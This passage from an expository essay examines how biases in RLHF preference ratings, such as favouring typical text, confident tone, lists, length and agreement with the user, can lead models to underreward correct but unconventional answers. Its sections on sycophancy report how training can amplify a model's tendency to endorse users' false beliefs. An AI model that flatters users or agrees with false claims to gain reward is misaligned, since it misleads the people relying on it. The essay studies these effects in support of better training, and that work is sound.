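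If raters pay more attention to some pairs than others, the resulting ranking can be reversed even when most raters choose correctly in every comparison. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A could be a correct but unusual answer whose advantages are hard to see, B a decent ordinary answer, and C an answer that is plainly worse than B. If the log-odds are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C, and 0.5 for B over C, raters choose the better answer about 52%, 52% and 62% of the time. If the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B above A.

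The reward model therefore ranks B first, although raters preferred A to both alternatives. B beats C so clearly that its score rises above A's. A developer can thus see most raters prefer an unusual correct answer in every comparison and still train a model that underrewards it.

Real preference data shows traces of this kind of inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. If each chatbot had a single underlying score, the log-odds around a loop (A over B, B over C, C over A) should add up to zero apart from chance. About 4.2% of the variation didn't fit any single set of scores, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, and a gap this large would be rare if the scores were consistent (p = 0.008). The misfit is small and became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also arise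 because different people voted on different questions, so it is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't prove it.

Recording how long raters take could help. Xing also analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice revealed a little about the size of the difference, while the choice itself revealed almost nothing.

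Judging an angle is much simpler than judging an argument, though. In *Bias in the Loop*, response times were nearly the same for right and wrong suggestions, so the times wouldn't have shown which suggestions needed rechecking. A rater may also decide quickly because the difference is obvious, or because they never noticed there was anything to check.

### Giving raters more time

In Xing's model, extra time helps if it raises attention. It could also show whether raters are missing a difference between two answers. A developer could randomly give some raters much longer on the same pairs and compare their choices with those of the other raters. If the unusual answer's share rises from 43% to 77% with more time, it is probably better, and the raters with less time missed why. If the answers are equally good, more attention should leave the split unchanged. This test assumes that the default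 doesn't change with time, but the developer doesn't need to know how large the default is.

Giving judges more time per comparison costs more but may be worth it. When the default and attention are known, the information each label gives about the true difference grows roughly with the square of attention. If doubling the time doubles attention, each label gives about four times as much information for twice the pay. Doubling the time is worthwhile if it raises attention by more than about 41%, since 1.41² is roughly 2.

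It is less clear that people with more time would pay more attention to the right things. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found that evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote more tests, but still made more mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, people who spent longer on the whole task were more likely to change correct suggestions. People may take longer when they find a task harder, so neither result shows that extra time causes mistakes. But the *BMJ* reviewers spent about two hours and still missed most major errors, so a longer time limit alone is unlikely to be enough.

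More time should help most when the rater knows how to check the answer. A rater with ten minutes can play the Monty Hall game with three cards and see that switching usually wins.

### AI-written critiques

Another remedy is to have an AI point out problems before the rater decides. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to criticise code written by other models. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the AI's critique to a human one 63% of the time, and the AI caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, although most of that data wasn't code and the AI had been trained to criticise code.

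*FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people who judged summaries with the help of AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without help.

Critiques can also save time. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people took an average of 22.4 minutes to answer items from an English exam, but 15.5 minutes to judge an AI's critiques of answers to them. On a set of mathematics questions, the AI alone was right 46.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who judged its answers and 56.3% for people who judged its critiques of answers. These gains are modest, and even judging critiques of the English answers took much longer than a typical preference comparison.

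Other results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right, then tested several simple ways of helping them catch its mistakes. None improved overall accuracy. In one of the two studies, showing arguments for both possible answers did help when the model was wrong, but since overall accuracy didn't improve, it may also have led to more mistakes when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more positive results and concluded that its evaluators had probably done well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

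How a critique affects an unusual correct answer depends on which answer it damages. A critic that finds the hidden mistake in a popular wrong answer gives the rater the information they lacked. But critics also invent problems, and a rater who already distrusts an unusual answer will easily believe an invented flaw in it. In the example with a default of −0.8, a critique that raises attention from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the unusual answer from 43% to 55%. If the critique also invents a flaw that lowers the log-odds by 0.5, the answer drops back to 43%.

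McAleese and colleagues found that people working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. A person can often test a claimed bug by running the code, but has no such test for a claimed weakness in advice or an argument. The critics were also trained on human feedback, so they may have picked up some of the raters' preference for conventional answers. A developer could check for this by giving a critic pairs of correct answers, one conventional and one unconventional, and counting the nonexistent flaws it reports in each.

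## What has been measured in preference data itself?

Most of the predictions about raters so far rest on experiments with reviewers. Preference datasets offer a more direct check because they record what raters chose. The ideal test would show raters many pairs of answers, one correct but unusual and the other popular but wrong, and count how often they picked the correct one. Researchers have mostly measured something easier. Some of their results concern correctness, because they compared answers that raters had scored as equally correct or counted the errors that raters missed. Other results concern only taste, such as a preference for bullet points, which hurts a correct answer only if that answer has none.

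### Typical text scores higher

The closest evidence comes from *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), which tested whether raters favour typical text when correctness is equal. It used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. From this it formed 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same question and having equal correctness scores. It measured typicality by how probable each answer was under a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no preference training. Such a model gives a high probability to text that resembles what people usually write.

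The more typical answer in a pair tended to score higher for helpfulness, which suggests that raters favored typicality or something that goes with it. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward gap was a weight, α, times the difference in average log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another, GLM 4.5. The standard errors were about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation scored higher 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the base model (odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1).

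The researchers then used all 28,283 pairs, including those with unequal correctness scores, and added the difference in correctness to the model. The weights fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

The same study also included a looser check on four preference datasets, with 2,500 pairs from each. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because good answers may be more probable than bad ones, and AI judges supplied some of the labels.

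### How training sharpens the preference

*Verbalized Sampling* describes the reward that raters' choices imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here x is the question, y is the answer, r_true is the reward the answer deserves on its merits, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives that answer. The noise term ε depends only on the question, so it cancels when raters compare two answers. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

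After ideal training with a drift penalty of strength β, the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). The typicality term contributes exp(α log π_ref / β), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the original π_ref gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Typicality therefore counts twice in training, just as base rates can.

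For example, suppose two answers are equally good and the base model gives the typical one four times as often. Without typicality bias, training would leave the odds at 4 to 1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the odds become 4^6.7, or about 10,800 to 1. For the model to give both answers equally often, the unusual answer would need a true reward lead of (α + β) × ln 4, or 0.93, which means unbiased raters would prefer it about 72% of the time. Without the bias, it would need a lead of β × ln 4, or 0.14, which means they would prefer it about 53% of the time.

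| Drift penalty β | Exponent (α = 0.57) | Odds of the typical answer, starting from 4 to 1 | True reward lead the unusual answer needs | Lead needed without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 8.8 to 1 | 2.18 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 19 to 1 | 1.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 10,800 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.14 |

The bias adds α × ln 4, or 0.79, to the required lead in every row. A stronger penalty for drift keeps equally good answers closer to their original odds, but it doesn't reduce the added amount.

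The lowest value of β in the table is realistic. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 for one training method and started another at 0.01. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1. However, the formula describes the result of ideal training, which real training only approximates.

### Why the exponent is only an illustration

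The equation uses the probability of a whole answer, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If both answers have n tokens, the difference in average log-probability is the total difference divided by n, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). For answers of 100 tokens and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.057, and odds of 4 to 1 rise only to 4.3 to 1. The figure of 10,800 to 1 applies only to answers one token long.

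A safer calculation starts from the measured effect. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets an extra reward of ln 1.42, or 0.35, whatever its length. Ideal training would multiply its odds against that rival by 1.42 at β = 1, and by about 33 at β = 0.1. Even by this calculation, a 59% to 41% preference in the ratings can strongly affect what the model says.

Some of the preference for predictable text may also be justified. Raters scored helpfulness, which includes clarity and coherence as well as correctness, and odd text is often less clear and coherent. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a paper on AI judges, which also tend to favour predictable text, cites evidence that making a model choose less probable words makes its writing less coherent. The fitted model also had no term for length, which could matter because longer answers are often easier to predict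 per token, as the earlier text gives clues to what follows. HelpSteer is also a noisy dataset, and Wang and colleagues note that only one person rated each answer.

The estimate could be too low for unconventional answers because the correctness scores were raters' opinions, not the results of a full check. If a rater wrongly scored an unusual correct answer as false, the researchers would have matched it with other answers scored as false, and the mistake would not count towards α. So the study shows that raters favour typical text among answers they consider equally correct, but not how often they mistake an unusual correct answer for a wrong one.

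*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that typicality bias, like other biases that raters share, doesn't go away with more data. The paper also reports that training on examples sometimes makes a model's answers too varied rather than less varied, so typicality bias is only one influence on what a model produces.

A model may still be able to give the answers that training made rare. *Verbalized Sampling* shows a chatbot giving the same joke each time a user asks for one about coffee. When the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the model gives five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of request produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Jokes and creative writing are matters of taste, though, and a user who asks for five answers to a factual question still has to work out which one is right.

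### Raters miss errors in confident answers

An older study, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), tested correctness more directly. The researchers asked models for product descriptions, summaries and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and another marked specific errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

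The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without instructions about tone, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. This is close to underrewarding, because a hesitant tone made accurate text look less accurate.

Answers that sounded more assertive got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since a confident tone may be justified when an answer is good. In a separate analysis of errors, refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

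Hosking and colleagues also sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though its facts hadn't changed. The reviewers in Mahoney's experiment similarly gave methods lower scores when they disliked a paper's results. A rater who finds an answer strange may therefore lower its correctness score as well as its overall score.

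The models in this study are several generations old, so today's error rates will be different. Even so, the results suggest a danger for unconventional answers, because a careful writer who contradicts a popular belief will often add qualifications, and raters may take them as signs of error.

### Agreeing with the user

A correct answer can also lose because it contradicts the person who asked. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply. In Chatbot Arena, users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. In two checks, the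 grader matched human judgements about 92% and 93% of the time.

The researchers took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less. A positive gap, in percentage points, means that raters tended to prefer agreement.

| What the user claimed | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
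|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| A valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| A contested factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| An invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of this preference is appropriate, because an answer should agree with a user who is right. The bottom row is more worrying, but the results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid claims about morals or relationships, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured answers that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from who the raters were and what they were asked to do. The comparison also didn't control for answer quality, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of agreement.

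*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in one preference dataset. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Many preference datasets contain AI-made labels, so this result shows that preference data can favour corrections, but not that human raters usually do.

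Even a weak preference for agreement can grow in training, much as typicality bias does. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training makes a model endorse false beliefs more often when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that endorse the belief than for answers that correct it. Because this average depends heavily on the highest rewards, a few flattering answers with very high rewards can be enough to cause the increase, even if corrections have a higher average reward. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model already agrees.

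In HH-RLHF pairs where one answer agreed with the user more than the other, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35. If the reward model gave that bonus to all agreement, whether or not the user was right, ideal training at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing by about 35. A model that endorsed a false claim 10% of the time before training would then endorse it 79% of the time, but one that started at 0.1% would reach only about 3%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that data full of valid claims could teach a model such a general bonus, even if raters had good reason to prefer agreement in each case.

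This bias depends on what the user believes, not on what most people believe. It would count against the right answer to the Monty Hall problem if the user were sure that switching makes no difference, but it would help an unorthodox answer if the user already held that view.

### Format, length and familiar words

Evidence on presentation is plentiful, but most of it concerns taste. Zhang and colleagues analysed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes and found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Longer answers with lists may also have had better content, so these figures can't separate the effect of format from that of content.

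Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, partly addressed this problem by controlling for length. They used a program to find recurring differences between answers in seven datasets, then tested which ones predicted raters' choices. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their results are about taste. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 percentage points more often. In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often.

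They found that in Community Alignment, answers recommending options off the beaten path won 7 points less often. This fits the idea that raters prefer familiar suggestions, though wanting a popular restaurant isn't a mistake. Tastes also varied between groups. Definitive answers did better on Reddit, while answers that asserted definite opinions did worse in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

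A reward model can exaggerate these preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared human judges' choices with those of reward models. Averaged over the five features, people slightly disliked the changes (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while reward models tended to score the changed answers higher (+0.36).

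Reward models' preference for lists probably comes from their training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat these labels as human choices, but *Verbalized Sampling* describes the same dataset as a mixture of human and AI labels. Reward models also favoured lists in the rewritten pairs, apparently because they had learned to associate format with quality. A correct answer in an unusual form could therefore get a low reward even if most people would have chosen it over the alternative.

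A small amount of slanted data can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed answers containing lists from a dataset, then added pairs in which the version with a list always won. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, but they raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Real raters are less consistent than these artificial labels, but the experiment shows that a reward model can readily learn to favor a simple visible feature when little else in the data contradicts it.

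Raters may also prefer certain words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a base model with the version Meta had trained further, partly on preferences, and listed words that the trained version used far more often, such as "nuanced" and "underscore". They then made 30 pairs of scientific abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the listed words and the other contained few. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the abstract with more of the listed words.

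The reward gap is only about 0.1, but at β = 0.1 ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured version by 2.6. The listed words are rarer in the base model's output, so this isn't typicality bias as *Verbalized Sampling* defines it. People can find a word appealing or impressive even when it isn't the most probable choice. The experiment didn't test whether the words made false statements more believable.

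### What raters say about their choices

The best evidence that raters do care about correctness comes from HelpSteer2, the successor to the dataset used in the typicality study. Wang and colleagues had raters explain their preferences in writing, then used an AI model to classify 6,618 of the explanations. By the model's count, raters discussed correctness or completeness in 61.4% of them, stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness in only 5.9%, and agreement with the user or imitation of the user's writing style in 1.4%.

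The raters' instructions may explain much of this. Wang and colleagues told raters to put following the user's request first and correctness second, ahead of formatting and clarity. Raters were also supposed to search the internet when unsure of a fact, prefer an answer that challenged a false premise, and choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. These rules address several of the biases found elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues take the low figures as a sign that their guidance worked.

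The count of stylistic reasons leaves out other aspects of presentation that Wang and colleagues counted separately. Good writing appeared in 38.0% of the explanations, structure in 13.5% and concision in 19.7%. These mentions show that raters considered more than whether the answer was true, but they don't show bias, because some of these qualities help a reader understand the answer.

Explanations also include only the reasons raters noticed and chose to write down. A rater who finds a familiar answer easier to believe will probably call it "more accurate", not "more typical". The HelpSteer2 results therefore don't contradict the typicality study, although they make it less likely that raters deliberately reward style over truth. A better test would be to show raters the same correct solution in familiar and unfamiliar forms and compare the correctness scores.

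### Unstable preferences

All these measurements assume that a rating reflects a preference the rater really has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't. People often answer survey questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various requests were.

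PRISM found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two very similar exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 19.9% of them. One rater gave the same reply to "Hello" a score of 10, then 50, then 100. In PluriHarms, when two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

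Even when each person is consistent, agreement between people can be low. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) estimates the reliability of a single person's rating of text at 0.24, and that of an average of about nine people's ratings at 0.74. The single-rater figure is lower than the 0.34 commonly reported for journal reviewers, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that this instability was partly systematic. The less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Background and personality explained little about who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring.

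Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain these raters' inconsistencies, which also appeared among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They don't show that removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model, and they accept that people may have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Their results concern harm and general quality, not whether an answer is correct, so we can't tell from them how inconsistent raters judge unconventional answers. Removing those raters would help unusual answers that are correct if inconsistent raters fall back on whatever looks familiar, but it would make underrewarding worse if the most consistent raters are the ones who always reject unfamiliar answers. A developer could find out by showing raters the same pairs twice, using questions with known answers, and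 comparing how accurately consistent and inconsistent raters judge the unusual answers.

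## Which correct answers are raters likely to underreward?

Raters get most ordinary comparisons right. In a small check in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them ties. In the other 57 pairs, they chose the answer that an AI judge had scored as more correct 41 times (72%). The evidence on reviewers and raters suggests that raters will do worse than usual on six kinds of correct answer, though some of these predictions have much better support than others. It also suggests that some unusual answers should do well.

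### Conclusions that contradict common belief

Suppose a rope tied tightly around the Earth's equator is made one metre longer, then raised to the same height all the way round. It would sit about 16 cm above the ground, because adding a metre to the circumference of any circle adds 1/(2π) metres to its radius. Many people expect a gap too small to see, so a rater may reject "16 cm" without doing the calculation.

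Raters will probably choose correct answers that contradict popular belief less often than correct answers that agree with it, even when both are equally easy to check. They have some reason to doubt an answer that contradicts popular belief, since most claims that contradict informed opinion are wrong. If raters behave like peer reviewers, they will also look harder for faults in such an answer.

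Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) came close to testing this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to a user who had stated one of them. One reply in each pair corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

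The test was hard because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each false reply and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. Raters still usually preferred the truth when it was well explained. The experiment had no matching questions on which popular belief was right, so it can't show how many of the raters' mistakes came from their beliefs and how many from the difficulty of the subject. If raters were equally accurate on both kinds of question, the prediction would be wrong.

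### Right results by an unfamiliar method

A farmyard has 35 chickens and rabbits, with 94 feet between them. Most people who remember school algebra would write two equations. A quicker way is to imagine every rabbit standing on its hind legs. That leaves 70 feet on the ground and 24 in the air, so there are 12 rabbits.

A rater can compare the equations with what they learned at school, but has to work through the standing-rabbits argument from scratch. A rater in a hurry may mistake that argument for a joke or a lucky trick.

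Mathematics teachers often have to judge unexpected solutions, and some seem to prefer methods they know. Van Dooren, Verschaffel and Onghena (2002), in *The Impact of Preservice Teachers' Content Knowledge on Their Evaluation*, found that future secondary school teachers in Flanders preferred algebra both when solving word problems and when evaluating students' solutions. Bingolbali (2011), in *Multiple Solutions to Problems in Mathematics Teaching*, surveyed about 500 classroom teachers and concluded that they didn't value different solutions and had difficulty grading them. Teachers may just want pupils to practise the method from the lesson, a reason preference raters don't have.

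Grading instructions can protect unconventional correct proofs or penalize them. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests AI graders on university-level proofs, required human experts to judge proofs on soundness rather than resemblance to a reference solution, and to give full credit to complete proofs by novel methods. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded AI proofs, required human judges to fail any proof that cited an obscure theorem they couldn't immediately find online. That rule guards against invented theorems, but it also fails correct proofs that cite real theorems the judges can't quickly find.

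*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared human and AI graders on 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but the AI grader matched the graduates only 67% of the time. The AI grader sometimes gave a lower grade because the student's approach differed from the instructor's. The teaching assistants used more discretion, and often disagreed only because one had missed an error.

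This was a small study of one course, but it suggests that people who know a subject well can judge unfamiliar methods. Most preference raters know the subject less well, so they should do worse. This prediction would be wrong if they chose the standing-rabbits solution as often as an equally clear solution that used a pair of equations.

### False premises and impossible tasks

A user asks how to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. The correct answer is that no method works for every angle, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837. A wrong answer can give twelve neat steps that produce an angle that looks right when the user checks it with a protractor. A rater who doesn't know about the proof will probably find the wrong answer more helpful.

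Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each rate 18 exchanges with an AI. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, correct answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, but on average, answers scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals.

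The people who disliked the refusals were right to, because every question had an answer. But if people prefer a false answer to none, raters who mistake an impossibility proof for a refusal are likely to mark it down heavily, even though the proof is much more useful than "I'm unable to answer that question". When the AI refused two of the 18 questions, explaining a refusal raised its average score from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. A model that often has to report bad news may therefore get less credit for explaining it.

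Raters seem to penalize an answer less for correcting a false premise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to flag answers that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. In pairs where only one answer had this fault, raters chose the faulty answer about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters were close to indifferent between the two answers when they should have preferred the one without the fault.

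Raters were harder on answers that wrongly challenged the user than on answers that wrongly agreed. When only one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, raters chose it about 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. A model trained on these choices would learn that wrongly challenging a user lowers its reward more than wrongly agreeing does. These percentages don't control for other differences between the answers, and AI graders agreed only moderately on which answers wrongly agreed with the user.

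Clear instructions might solve much of the problem. Wang and colleagues instructed HelpSteer2 raters to prefer answers that express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and answers that challenge a false premise. The prediction that raters underreward correct challenges and impossibility proofs would be wrong if raters without such guidelines chose them as reliably as other correct answers.

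### Answers that combine distant fields

The three medians of a triangle, which run from each corner to the middle of the opposite side, always meet at one point. A physicist can prove this by putting equal weights at the corners. The weights at the ends of a side balance at its middle, so the balance point of all three weights must lie on the median to that side. This is true of every side, and there is only one balance point, so all three medians pass through it.

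To judge this proof, a rater has to know some geometry and some mechanics. If 60% of raters know enough geometry, 60% know enough mechanics, and the two are independent, only 36% can follow the whole argument. The others have to trust it or choose an answer they understand.

The evidence that raters are likely to underreward unconventional correct answers is weak and comes from studies of peer review. Journals accepted papers less often when they lacked a conventional core, but evaluators gave higher scores to research proposals from outside their own field.

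If raters penalize the physics proof because they don't know physics, raters who know both physics and geometry should not penalize it. If they do, they must have some other reason. And if raters who know only geometry choose the physics proof as often as an equally clear geometric proof, there is no penalty.

### A small visible flaw beside a smooth wrong answer

Raters can easily see a spelling mistake, but to notice a factual error they have to know the fact or look it up. A correct answer with a spelling mistake may therefore be rated below a well-written answer with factual errors.

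*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested this directly. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions correctly or with deliberate faults, and the researchers then edited the answers by hand where necessary. The faults included spelling mistakes, bad grammar and several major factual errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. 377 crowdworkers compared 5,280 pairs of answers. A second group of 20 people, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, compared 200 of the pairs.

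Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. An Elo rating is a Bradley-Terry reward on a different scale, so the difference between two answers' ratings implies how often one is expected to beat the other.

| Correct answer | Expected wins against a 100-word answer with major factual errors (crowdworkers) | Same, for raters with master's degrees |
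|---|---|---|
| About 100 words, no faults | 59% | 83% |
| About 100 words, spelling mistakes | 52% | 80% |
| About 100 words, bad grammar | 49% | 78% |
| About 50 words, no faults | 42% | 69% |
| About 50 words, bad grammar | 35% | 45% |

These percentages count a tie as half a win. The crowdworkers barely favored correct answers over wrong ones even when the correct answer had no faults, and bad grammar cancelled that small advantage. The more educated raters did much better, though they judged so few pairs that their figures are rough. Both groups preferred a long answer with major errors to a correct answer that was short and ungrammatical.

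This is the clearest direct evidence for any of the six predictions, but the faults were in language rather than reasoning, and today's AI models rarely make grammatical mistakes. A skipped step or a wrong intermediate number might bother raters more or less than bad grammar does. Raters can also learn to treat slips lightly. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* had instructions to deduct one point out of seven for an easily fixed calculation mistake and still count the proof as correct. The prediction would be wrong if correcting the slip did not change how often raters chose the answer.

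### Brief and properly hedged answers

In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers were expected to prefer a correct 50-word answer to its 100-word version only about a third of the time. Some of them probably wanted more detail, which isn't a mistake. But they were also expected to choose a longer answer with major errors over the short correct one 58% of the time, which is harder to defend.

Teachers also disagree about brevity. An article in the education magazine Tes reports that teachers comparing pupils' mathematics ranked solutions with only the correct answer low and those with some working high, even when the reasoning was inaccurate. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Thinking more creatively about maths assessment* quotes reactions to one short solution that range from "Elegant and I love it" to "I don't like it". Raters who differ this much might add mostly noise to the feedback.

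Raters may also underreward correct answers that express uncertainty. If someone asks whether coffee protects the heart, a good answer is that the evidence comes mainly from observational studies and can't settle the question, but a rater may prefer a plain yes. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four preference datasets and found that raters chose texts with phrases like "I think" 9% less often than plain statements. Emphatically confident texts also did worse than plain statements. On questions about capital cities, a reward model trained on these datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86.

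These results don't prove that raters underreward hedged answers, because a hedge about a well-known capital deserves a lower score and the dataset analysis didn't check whether the hedged texts were right. But accurate hedges are useful. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people played a trivia game with an AI whose hedges matched its accuracy. They learned which phrases to trust and made the right decision 97% of the time. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), putting hedges only on an AI's mistakes reduced the share of mistakes that people accepted from 59% to 34%. When the hedges reflected the AI's own uncertainty, which was a less reliable guide to its mistakes, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

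AI judges also mark down hedged answers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), one judge chose a stronger model's answers over a weaker model's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers. All seven AI models in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave hedged interview answers lower scores than confident ones. Replacing human raters with AI judges may therefore not help.

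The prediction about hedging would be wrong if raters chose hedged answers at least as often as confident ones on questions where experts are unsure.

### Unusual answers that should do well

Mild novelty may not lower a correct answer's rating and could even raise it. Reviewers of grant proposals and journal papers penalised only the most unusual work. A rater might enjoy an explanation that compares a vaccine to a fire drill because the comparison is fresh and easy to follow. However, the HelpSteer raters favoured typical text, even though most of the answers they saw were probably not very strange. This prediction is wrong if raters choose a standard explanation over an equally clear fresh one.

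Raters should reward an unusual correct answer more if it is presented in a familiar way. Journals favoured papers that combined a surprising element with a conventional background. The rope answer could begin with the textbook formula for a circumference, work through the numbers and only then point out that the result is surprising. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) shows that AI judges' scores for a scientific idea depend on writing style even when the content is the same. The prediction would be wrong if changing only the presentation made no difference to human raters' scores.

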